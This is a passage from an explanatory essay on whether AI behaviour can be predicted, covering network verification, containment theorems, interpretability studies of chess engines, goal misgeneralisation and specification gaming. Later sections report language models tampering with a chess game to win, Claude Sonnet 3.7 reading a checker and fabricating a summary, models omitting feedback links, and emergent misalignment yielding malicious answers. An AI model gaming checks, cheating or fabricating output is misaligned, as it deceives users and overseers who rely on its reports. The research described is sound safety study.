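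The people who proposed the problems chose ones that were neither trivial nor hopeless, and set time limits such as 20 seconds for each sentence, so these results do not show that tools can verify 94% of what a designer might want to know. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed some of the harder problems, had first tried α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers. Each question was whether small changes to one picture could change its label. With up to 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of them overall, and 14% for one of the networks.

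The tools can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to provide a valid counterexample; the winner did so once. Rounding adds to the difficulty, because many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer running it rounds the results. An input very close to the limit may therefore break the rule in one calculation and not in the other, so Ladner and colleagues checked every counterexample with one fixed version of the software.

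The transformers in the competition had two or three layers each, and their designers had simplified them to make verification possible. Language models are far larger. Specifying what a language model should never output is also much harder than specifying that a picture's label should stay the same.

A verification tool might prove that a chess engine's network never rates a certain kind of position above +100. The proof would cover many positions, but it would not show which move the engine plays in any of them, because the move depends on how the search combines thousands or millions of such ratings.

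### Shortcuts and coarser predictions

People can sometimes find out what a program will output without running it. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion, one at a time, performs about a billion additions. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same answer, 500,000,000,500,000,000, in three operations.

Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, proposed that there is no shortcut for predicting what many systems will do. He called these systems *computationally irreducible*, meaning that finding out what they do after a million steps takes something like a million steps of work. Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* cites this idea alongside Rice's theorem as if the two had the same standing. But Rice's theorem has been proved, whereas the irreducibility of a particular system is usually a conjecture. People may fail to find a shortcut because none exists or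 because they have not looked in the right place.

Some shortcuts in chess programming are not obvious, such as alpha-beta pruning. Another is Ruoss and colleagues' network, which picks the same move as Stockfish more often than not without searching. There may be no shortcut that predicts the rest of Stockfish's moves, but nobody has proved that there is none.

Wolfram's standard examples are *cellular automata*. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1, and all the cells change together according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. Under rule 110, a cell becomes 0 if it and its two neighbours are all 0, if they are all 1, or if only the left neighbour is 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. This rule produces such complicated patterns that, with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation a computer can.

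Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, showed that some irreducible automata become predictable when described in less detail. They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that governs these larger cells. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains the test for the new rule. Simplifying the starting row and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original automaton in full and then simplifying the final row. Rule 110 has a simplified version that passes this test and is much easier to predict.

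Physics relies on the same idea. *Prediction* (2010), a survey of what people can forecast in complex systems, gives the example of an office containing about 10<sup>25</sup> air molecules. Nobody can say where a given molecule will go after a few collisions, but the temperature of the room is easy to predict.

Some coarse facts about chess hold whatever the players do. The number of pieces on the board never rises, and a bishop that starts on a light square stays on light squares. Anyone can predict these things without searching through possible moves. Predicting who will win is also coarser than predicting the players' moves, but it relies on past games rather than an exact rule like Israeli and Goldenfeld's.

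Israeli and Goldenfeld's result is also limited, because a simplified version of a system can leave out the details that someone cares about, and some simplified versions are themselves irreducible. A coarser prediction is useful to a designer only if it answers the designer's question.

### Undecidability arguments about AI

Writers on AI often draw much stronger conclusions from these theorems. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who wrote that Turing and Church had shown that it is impossible to ensure an algorithm has certain properties "without actually running said algorithm". *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) goes further and describes computers as inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before running them.

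Neither claim follows from the halting problem. Running a program does not solve that problem, because a program that has not stopped after a year might stop the next day. And people can often prove what a program will do without running it.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian, Rahwan and colleagues (2016), contains a good example. It discusses *busy beavers*, very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The record holder at the time among programs with six internal states stops after more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps. No computer could carry out that many steps one by one, so people must have found a shortcut to show that it stops.

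The paper's main argument, which appeared in a journal in 2021, is more careful. Alfonseca and colleagues consider a machine that runs a program R on an input D describing the state of the world, and then acts on the result. To contain the machine, in their sense, is to stop it whenever R would harm people and to let it run whenever it would not. They argue that no program can do this:

1. Suppose a program could always decide correctly whether running R on D will harm people.
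2. Take any other program T and any input I for it.
3. Write a program that first runs T on I, without any contact with the outside world, and then does something harmful.
4. This program harms people only if T stops on I.
5. Deciding whether it is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is valid, but it has little to do with intelligence or harm. If the last instruction printed "hello" instead of causing harm, the same steps would show that no program can always tell whether another will print "hello". The difficulty comes entirely from T, which someone has deliberately put before the harmful action. The theorem applies equally to checking ordinary software, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety.

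Even a designer who cares about only one program may be unable to predict its behaviour on every input. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program that its input describes. If such a machine has unlimited time and memory, no method can correctly predict what it will do on every input, even though its own program never changes.

But real machines have limited time and memory, and a designer can add a stricter limit. The definition of containment is also very demanding, because the guard must stop every harmful program and no harmless ones. A guard that stops everything it cannot prove safe within an hour would never let a harmful program through, though it would block many harmless ones. The theorem does not rule out such a guard, but it leaves open how many useful programs would pass, which matters far more in practice.

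Alfonseca and colleagues rejected the idea of restricting machines to kinds of program that people can verify. They argued that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. But programmers also write chess engines in general-purpose languages, and those engines always stop. Sensors deliver only a finite amount of data before a machine has to act. The objection is stronger in practice, because the verification tools of 2026 are far from able to handle such a system.

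Melo and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to such results. They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is *aligned*, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a function that judges them. But they stress that this limit applies to arbitrary systems, and designers can choose how to build theirs. They can start with parts they have proved to be safe and combine them in ways they have proved to preserve safety. They can build an unlimited number of systems this way, all with the same guarantee.

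Melo and colleagues want every system to be certain to stop. A single pass through a neural network always stops, but a program that runs the network in a loop may not. A language model keeps generating text until it produces a token that marks the end, which might never happen, so designers impose a maximum length. An *agent*, a program that calls the model repeatedly to carry out a task, needs a separate limit. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

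The title of Melo and colleagues' paper claims that machines that halt "resolve" the problem, which is too strong. Limiting the number of steps makes questions about a system decidable, but the researchers acknowledge that answering them may take far too long and that the system may do harm before it stops. They also assume that someone has already written the function that judges the outputs. A programmer can write one for "never make an illegal chess move" from a few pages of rules, but nobody knows how to write one for "never harm anyone". A function that judges one output at a time can also miss harm that an agent causes through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

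Building a guarantee into the system works best where the rule is simple and a small part of the system can enforce it. AlphaZero's block on illegal moves is an example. A proof that the few lines of code that block them are correct would cover every position and every possible set of weights, so nobody would have to verify the network.

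## What can be read inside a chess network

The code that blocks illegal moves is short enough for a person to check, but a learned engine's preference among legal moves comes from the network's weights, not from any comparable piece of code. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out the weights, but the version of Leela Chess Zero examined in several recent studies has about 109 million of them, and a single weight means nothing by itself.

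Researchers learn more by looking at what the network computes from a particular position. Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called *activations*, and passes them to the next layer. Unlike the weights, the activations change from one position to another. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside trained networks.

Most of this work on chess studies the network without its search, so it concerns the network's initial ranking of moves. The full engine may change that ranking after searching.

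### Probing for human concepts

A *probe* is a simple formula that tries to work out some fact about a position from the network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AlphaZero's network registers that the opponent is threatening checkmate on the next move:

1. An ordinary chess program goes through thousands of positions and labels each one according to whether the threat exists.
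2. The researcher runs the network on every position and records the activations at one layer.
3. A training procedure gives each activation a weight, so that the weighted sum is high when the threat exists and low when it does not.
4. The researcher tests the formula on new positions.

If the layer had only two activations, they might typically be 0.9 and 0.2 when the threat exists, and 0.3 and 0.6 when it does not. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.7 with the threat and −0.3 without it, so a probe that reports a threat whenever the result is above zero would usually be right. The probe's formula has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the threat itself from the placement of the pieces, and its success would not show whether the network had computed it.

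In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, probed AlphaZero for a wide range of human chess concepts. AlphaZero is a good test case because its training data included no human games from which it could have copied these concepts.

The researchers trained AlphaZero's network for a million steps, saved copies along the way and probed each of its 20 layers for chess concepts. They took some concepts, such as king safety and mobility, from the hand-written evaluation function of an old version of Stockfish. They programmed another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and details of the pawn structure. They took the positions for the probes from 100,000 human games. For concepts with a numerical value, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000. Each layer has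 16,384 activations, and the training penalised probes that used many of them.

They scored the numerical probes with a standard measure of fit:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here *c* is the concept's true value in a position, *ĉ* is the probe's estimate and *c̄* is the average value over all the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. When predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, the probes scored above 0.75 after ten layers of a well-trained network, so their typical error was less than half that of always guessing the average.

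Many concepts became easier to read from AlphaZero's network after about 32,000 training steps, 3% of the way through training. Its choice of opening moves also changed quickly around then, and a second training run followed much the same course. For predicting the network's estimate of who would win, material mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later.

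The opponent's threat of checkmate became easier to read with each successive layer of the network. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins.

The researchers also examined the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish plays out pending captures before it evaluates a position, so its evaluation function does not need to account for the imminent loss of a queen. AlphaZero's search does not do this, so its network has to account for the capture.

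The probes could barely detect some concepts, many of them to do with pawns, and there is no set score above which a network "has" a concept. A probe may also be detecting something that merely tends to occur alongside the concept. Even when it detects the concept itself, the network may not use that information, so a designer who learns that the network represents a mating threat does not yet know how it will respond.

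### Patching and look-ahead in Leela

To find out whether an activation affects the move, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens to the move. One way is *activation patching*, which replaces the activation with the one the same network computes for a slightly different position.

Without any search, Leela's network has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used patching to investigate whether it plays this well by recognising patterns or by considering future moves.

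One of their puzzles shows how patching works. White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test the squares one at a time:

1. They ran the network on the puzzle and noted the probability it gave to the knight move.
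2. They made a small change on the square h6 that greatly altered Leela's choice of move, ran the network on this second position and saved its activations.
3. They ran the network on the original puzzle again, but at one layer they replaced the activations for a single square with the saved ones.
4. They let the remaining layers finish as usual and checked how far the probability of the knight move had fallen.

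In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two positions differed only on that square. In the late layers, the most important square was g6, where the knight was about to land. In the middle layers, it was h4, where the rook would give checkmate two single moves later.

The pattern held across 22,500 puzzles. The researchers measured the effects in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct move divided by the probability it gives all other moves. At layer 10, patching the square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which divides the odds by about 6.5 and would turn a 50% chance into 13%. Among the squares not involved in the first move, the third move or the change to the position, the largest effect averaged 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%.

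They then looked for the part of the network that connects the third move to the first. Leela's network moves information between squares through *attention heads*, each of which has a 64 × 64 table of numbers that control how much each square receives from every other. One head in the twelfth layer often passed information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting the number for that pair of squares to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, so the network probably also connects the two moves in other ways.

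The researchers also trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. It was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

These results apply to a narrow selection of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because the network might solve easy puzzles without looking ahead. They also removed those that Leela got wrong, because the researchers would not know which future moves to look for. This left 2.5% of the puzzles. In 83% of those, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the results were weaker in the others. They did not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position or test whether it compares different lines.

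In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined both questions with the same network. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found large differences between the groups. The head in the twelfth layer mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move landed on a different square. In two groups where the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move, patching any single head had little effect.

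Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although his probes read the seventh with low accuracy, and it seems close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks. He studied alternative lines in 609 puzzles. When he disrupted the squares that one line depended on, the network often switched to the other, as a player who had considered both might.

### Puzzles that the network solves and then gets wrong

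Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of positions where a chess network does not play the move that its internal look-ahead favours. Finding look-ahead inside a network is therefore not enough to predict its moves reliably.

Researchers adapted the *logit lens* to show what move Leela's chess network would choose if it stopped early. The network has 15 layers, followed by a final stage that turns the last layer's activations into a probability for each move. The researchers fed the activations of earlier layers to this final stage, with some adjustments. The network played better with each added layer, improving slowly at first and then very quickly. In a tournament without search, it was rated 1670 when it stopped one layer early and 2268 when it used all 15.

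Although the last layers improve the network's play overall, they sometimes replace a winning move with a worse one. The researchers call these cases *forgotten puzzles*. Using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficult puzzles, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. To exclude cases where an earlier layer found the right move by luck, they included a puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the moves before it had been played.

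In these positions the look-ahead seemed to work normally. The square of the third move had an unusually large effect in the middle layers, and the same attention head carried information back to the first move. Probes read the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for the puzzles that the network solved. In one forgotten puzzle, the network gave the winning move a final probability of 5.8%, and cutting the link between the third move and the first reduced it to 1.0%. So the network was still using the look-ahead, although it gave another move a higher probability.

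The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% of them the network chose a quiet move instead. The network also estimates who will win, and in 97% of the puzzles its estimate was more favourable after the correct move than after the move it chose. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe moves, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

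To test this, they changed the activations near the end of the network so that it would give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. On 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 no longer solved. On the separate collection of forgotten puzzles, the same change recovered 71.7%.

This is good evidence that caution suppresses many winning moves. It is weaker evidence that caution specifically overrides the look-ahead, because the change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Making the network bolder seems to help with puzzles in general, and bold moves are correct more often in puzzles than in ordinary games. The researchers acknowledge that they have not found how the network implements the preference, and they ran these experiments on only one network, though they saw forgotten puzzles in several.

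The researchers also checked whether the training target was wrong. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, they would have pushed the network towards the right answer. The full engine also finds the winning moves when it has enough time to search.

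A designer who relied on an accurate reading of the network's look-ahead would wrongly predict its play in every one of these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will do.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues could find only the concepts they thought to look for. A network that plays better than any person may also use ideas that people have no words for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

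The researchers started from AlphaZero's search. In a given position, the search produces a line that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Let **z**<sup>+</sup> be the network's activations for a position in the preferred line, and **z**<sup>−</sup> its activations for the matching position in a worse one. The researchers looked for a list of weights **v**, one for each activation, such that

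$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{+} \geq \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}^{-}$$

at each step along the lines, with as few weights as possible different from zero. Each such list is a candidate concept. It gives every position a score, and the positions with the highest scores serve as examples of the concept.

Most candidate concepts are useless to people, so the researchers applied two filters. They trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then chose more of the stronger version's moves in new positions. They also required that patterns from AlphaZero's games account for the concept better than patterns from human games.

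The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated the concepts. They then studied examples with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles. The right answer was the move AlphaZero chose, so their scores measure how well they could predict AlphaZero's choices.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint, reports that all four players improved, with scores rising from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each player saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in the whole study, and the percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the four together found 13 of AlphaZero's 52 moves before the teaching and 24 of 52 afterwards, and the player who improved least solved one extra puzzle.

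These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the study had so few players and puzzles. It compared each grandmaster only with their own earlier score, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. Even after the lessons, these players, among the best in the world, missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time. But the researchers deliberately chose ideas that are rare in human play, so the scores are weak evidence of how often grandmasters would predict AlphaZero's moves in ordinary positions.

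### Readings in unfamiliar positions

A probe that works on ordinary chess positions may fail on unusual ones. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested this on the largest of the networks that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to imitate Stockfish. They used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position and so makes memorised openings useless.

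They trained probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knights on secure advanced squares, using 1,500 expert-labelled positions from standard chess. They then tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960. Their most accurate type of probe had recognised the concepts 77% to 86% of the time in standard chess, and its accuracy fell by between 4 and 11 percentage points. (The paper's abstract describes the drop as 10–20%, which is more than most of its own results show.)

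The experiment by Lomasov and colleagues shows that a designer cannot assume a probe will stay equally accurate when the kind of position changes. It does not establish their conclusion that the network relies on memorised patterns and does not understand the concepts, because a probe trained on standard positions may itself have learned patterns that do not carry over to Chess960. New probes trained only on Chess960 positions also had low accuracy, but 240 positions are very few to train on.

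The probes' accuracy also fell in deeper layers, to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. The researchers describe the deep layers as increasingly "alien". McGrath and colleagues had seen a similar fall for some concepts in AlphaZero, such as threats, but offered more ordinary explanations. The network may already have used and discarded the information, or it may store it in a form that a simple probe can't read.

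A study of another game, Sokoban, came closer to explaining behaviour in a new kind of situation. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid and onto target squares. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban and finds groups of activations that mark the squares along which the network plans to push a box. The network extends this plan a little at a time.

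The researchers then gave the network a level of 40 by 40 squares, and it failed. The marks faded as the plan grew, so the network could not extend the plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. When they altered the weights to prevent the fading, the marks reached further, and after 100 steps the player was halfway through the level. Someone who knew about the fading could have predicted, without running the network, that it would have trouble with any level that requires a long push. A network that plays a puzzle game with a few simple rules is much easier to explain this way than one that plays chess.

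### Four things a study can achieve

"Understanding" a chess network can mean several things. It can mean finding a concept, which is being able to tell from the activations that a position has some feature. It can also mean explaining a move after the network has chosen it, or predicting a move in a position that neither the researcher nor the probe has seen before. For a designer, the most useful result would be to predict how the network behaves in a new kind of situation.

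| Achievement | Studies that reach it | How far they get |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a concept | McGrath and colleagues; Lomasov and colleagues; Schut and colleagues | Many concepts, but some are unreadable and accuracy falls in Chess960 |
| Explaining a move afterwards | Jenner and colleagues; Cruz; Sandmann and colleagues | Partial explanations of tactical puzzles, in one network |
| Predicting a move in an unseen position | Jenner and colleagues; Schut and colleagues | A probe reads the third move in 92% of selected puzzles; grandmasters find 42% to 58% of AlphaZero's moves |
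| Predicting behaviour in a new kind of situation | *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, in part | Explains a failure on an oversized Sokoban level |

The 92% figure is of limited use for prediction because it applies only to puzzles that Leela solves, and we can't know in advance whether Leela will solve a new one. An easier way to predict the rook move is to set up the position after the knight sacrifice and the pawn capture and run the network on it. The probe is more useful as evidence that the rook move was already part of the reason for the sacrifice.

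Looking inside a network can tell a designer more than running it when the result applies to many positions. Running the network on a forgotten puzzle would reveal only that mistake, while Sandmann and colleagues' work suggests where to expect others. In their general collection of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those the network solved. The odds that the network forgets a puzzle instead of solving it are therefore nearly four times as high when the puzzle involves a sacrifice. A designer could use this to choose which positions to test, or to give the engine more time to search when a sacrifice is available.

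A designer could have found that pattern by sorting the network's mistakes, but only the work on the activations could show that the network had often found the right move before rejecting it. That matters for repairs because a designer might train a network that cannot find a combination by giving it more examples, whereas one that finds it but chooses a safer move may need only a small adjustment near the end of its computation.

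### Understanding a player stronger than oneself

Vinge's principle also implies that if people can remember an explanation of AlphaZero and use it during a game, they will either still be unable to predict many of its moves or become much stronger players. The lessons seem to have made the grandmasters slightly stronger.

This limit does not apply to a computer, which can use an explanation of any practical length. The shorter explanations are still useful to people, because a person can often understand a plan they would never have found. A beginner may not think of putting a knight on g6, where a pawn can take it. But once someone explains that the capture allows the rook to give checkmate on h4, the beginner can see why the move works. They can also predict that the rook will go to h4 if Black takes the knight, and that the sacrifice would not work if a black piece guarded h4. One sentence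 about the plan covers all of these cases, while a list of the engine's moves would need a separate entry for each.

However, the explanation has to describe what the network acts on. In a forgotten puzzle, a researcher could correctly read a plan to sacrifice the knight and still see the network make a quiet move. A reading is safer to rely on if changing the relevant activations changes the move, and safer still if the plan has determined the move in many similar positions.

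An explanation could also reveal a network's goal, which would help a designer more than knowing any particular plan. McGrath and colleagues go some way towards this by showing that AlphaZero's estimates came to give weight to king safety and mobility as well as material. But researchers already knew that AlphaZero's training rewarded winning, so these studies did not test whether they could discover an unknown goal.

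## When the objective itself is learned

Deep Blue's team wrote the goal of winning into the program that chose its moves. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions through training, but its search still applies the rules of chess, so a line that ends in checkmate counts as a win whatever the network estimates. In both engines, a designer can point to the code that defines winning.

A language model has no such place, because none of its weights specifies what the model is for. Its designers influence it through training. They first teach it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Then they *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions. They may also use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.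 Researchers call such scores *rewards*, including AlphaZero's +1, 0 and −1.

The designers choose the data and the rewards, and training finds weights that do well on them. The resulting system's *learned goal* is what it pursues, which may differ from the objective its designers trained it on. People have to infer a learned goal from what the system does, because they can't look it up. Some systems may not pursue any one thing consistently enough to have a goal.

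### Why the same training fits different goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes. They then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The program had been rewarded only for reaching something that was both yellow and a line, so its training did not determine which of the two objects it should go to.

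Real networks have far more than two weights, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose a program scores each object with the formula

$$s = aY + bL$$

where *Y* is 2 for a yellow object and 0 for any other, *L* is 1 for a line and 0 for any other, and training sets the weights *a* and *b*. (*Y* is larger because this imaginary network responds more strongly to colour than to shape.) Reaching the yellow line earns a reward of 10, so training adjusts the weights until 2*a* + *b* = 10. Many pairs of weights satisfy that equation:

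| *a* | *b* | Yellow line, in training | Yellow gem | Red line | Where the program goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Gem |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 | Gem |
| 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | Line |

All four pairs are perfect in training, so which one the program ends up with depends on how the training works. The usual method changes the weights in small steps, each in proportion to how strongly it affects the error. Here *a* affects the score twice as much as *b*, so if both start at zero, *a* grows twice as fast. They stop at *a* = 4 and *b* = 2, and the program goes to the gem. If the network had responded more strongly to shape, the same mazes and rewards would have produced a program that goes to the line.

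In the real experiment, the program went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in its way. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour whichever goal is easier to learn.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if, in every training situation, exactly the same policies are best for both. More training of the same kind does not resolve the ambiguity, because even a billion mazes with yellow lines would not rule out any row of the table. Similarly, if an engine learned only from games in which the side with more pieces won, its training would fit "win the game" and "keep more pieces" equally well.

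A designer who notices the ambiguity can remove it. If some mazes also give 10 for a red line and nothing for a yellow gem, only the last row still fits. But a large network can respond to a huge number of features, and the designer has to think of the ones that happen to occur together.

### Badly stated objectives and wrongly learned goals

Sometimes a system does exactly what its designers reward, but they have rewarded the wrong thing, as in Wiener's bottle factory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this *goal misspecification*. It describes an experiment in which people's feedback made AI systems better at convincing those people that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers.

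In *goal misgeneralisation*, the designers reward the right thing but the system still learns a different goal. The maze program is an example if its designers wanted it to collect lines.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish a badly stated objective from a wrongly learned goal by how the system scores on the designers' own reward. If the objective was badly stated, the system scores highly while doing something the designers did not intend. If the system learned the wrong goal, it scores poorly once its situation changes. The first problem needs a better reward, and the second needs more varied training.

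### Language models that cheated at chess

In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, had several language models play chess against Stockfish. A general-purpose language model has almost no chance of beating Stockfish at chess, but these models could also access the computer running the game, and some tampered with the game.

Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* reports that the researchers ran hundreds of tests between 10 January and 13 February. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat 37% of the time and DeepSeek R1 11% of the time, and no other model did so without prompting. Only o1-preview succeeded, winning 6% of its games. According to Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing*, the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers gave them additional prompts.

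If the objective is only to win, a system can achieve it by tampering with the game. The objective omits the requirement to play by the rules, which any chess player would take for granted.

Time magazine reported the results before Palisade published them, and Xataka On notes that others questioned the researchers' conclusions almost immediately. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as writing that the problem of making AI agents safe "is not solved yet", and reports that they did not take the cheating as a sign that machines would take over. The models faced an opponent they could not beat honestly and had a way to cheat, so the 37% rate is weak evidence of how often o1-preview would cheat at a task it could do.

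In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) described the chess study as a single toy setting and built eight more varied ones. They counted a model as gaming its task if it scored highly by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one setting, the model had to summarise several articles, but the file for one of them was empty. The model knew that a program would check only that every answer was there and had the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the checking program and made up a summary. In another, a model working in customer service had to send every customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers measured whether it left out the link more often when the customer was angry.

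Every model gamed its task at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 had the highest rates, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason at length. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170% relative to the rate before training. On average, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase may come from greater skill, because before this training the models often could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

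Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw, or letting it give up on a task, made gaming much less common but did not stop it. From these results, designers can predict that a reasoning model will sometimes exploit a flawed test, even if they cannot say which flaw it will find.

### The program that ran past the coin

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play it, giving a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

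When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the program still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually without picking up the coin. It missed the coin somewhat less often than a program that could not detect it would have, so the coin still affected its behaviour to some degree.

One part of the program chose the actions and another estimated the reward to come. The estimate was highest at the end of the level, and adding or removing the coin did not noticeably change it. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The program reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, moving away from where its estimate of reward was highest. The goals "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" were all consistent with the training, and the two parts of the program had learned different goals.

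A program that misses the coin might also have no goal and simply be failing. To separate these cases, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that a program takes. One assumes that the program is pursuing some goal *R*, and averages over the possible goals according to how likely each was beforehand, η(*R*):

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

One explanation of the program's path averages over possible goals, and the other averages over rules of behaviour that have no goal. If the first makes the path more probable and the reward is still low, the program has learned the wrong goal. In a small grid world, the odds were millions to one in favour of a goal for a program that headed for the place where its target used to be. Another program had memorised one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else, and the probability that it had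 a goal was only 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, and it is hard to say in advance how likely each possible goal is.

The failure was easy to reduce once the researchers knew about it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the program then found coins anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program that kept learning in the changed levels, without any information about rewards there, learned to go for the coin.

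But a program can score well and still need such a repair. In two maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), every program, including those that later pursued the wrong goal, scored well on levels where the intended goal and the wrong one led to the same place.

Researchers had predicted failures of this kind before anyone produced them. In 2019, Matthew Barnett suggested one of the tests, in which a program earns rewards only for opening chests and trains in mazes where keys are scarce. Langosco and colleagues built this game and tested the program in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

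### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported another effect of training, which they had discovered by accident. They found that training a language model to write insecure code could make it give malicious answers about subjects unrelated to code, and they called this *emergent misalignment*.

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how the team made what Betley called a "totally accidental finding". They were studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. When they asked the model to rate its own alignment out of 100, it answered 40, so they went on to ask it harmless questions, such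 as what to do when bored or what it wished for. Some of the answers called for enslaving humanity, and one suggested poisoning a husband.

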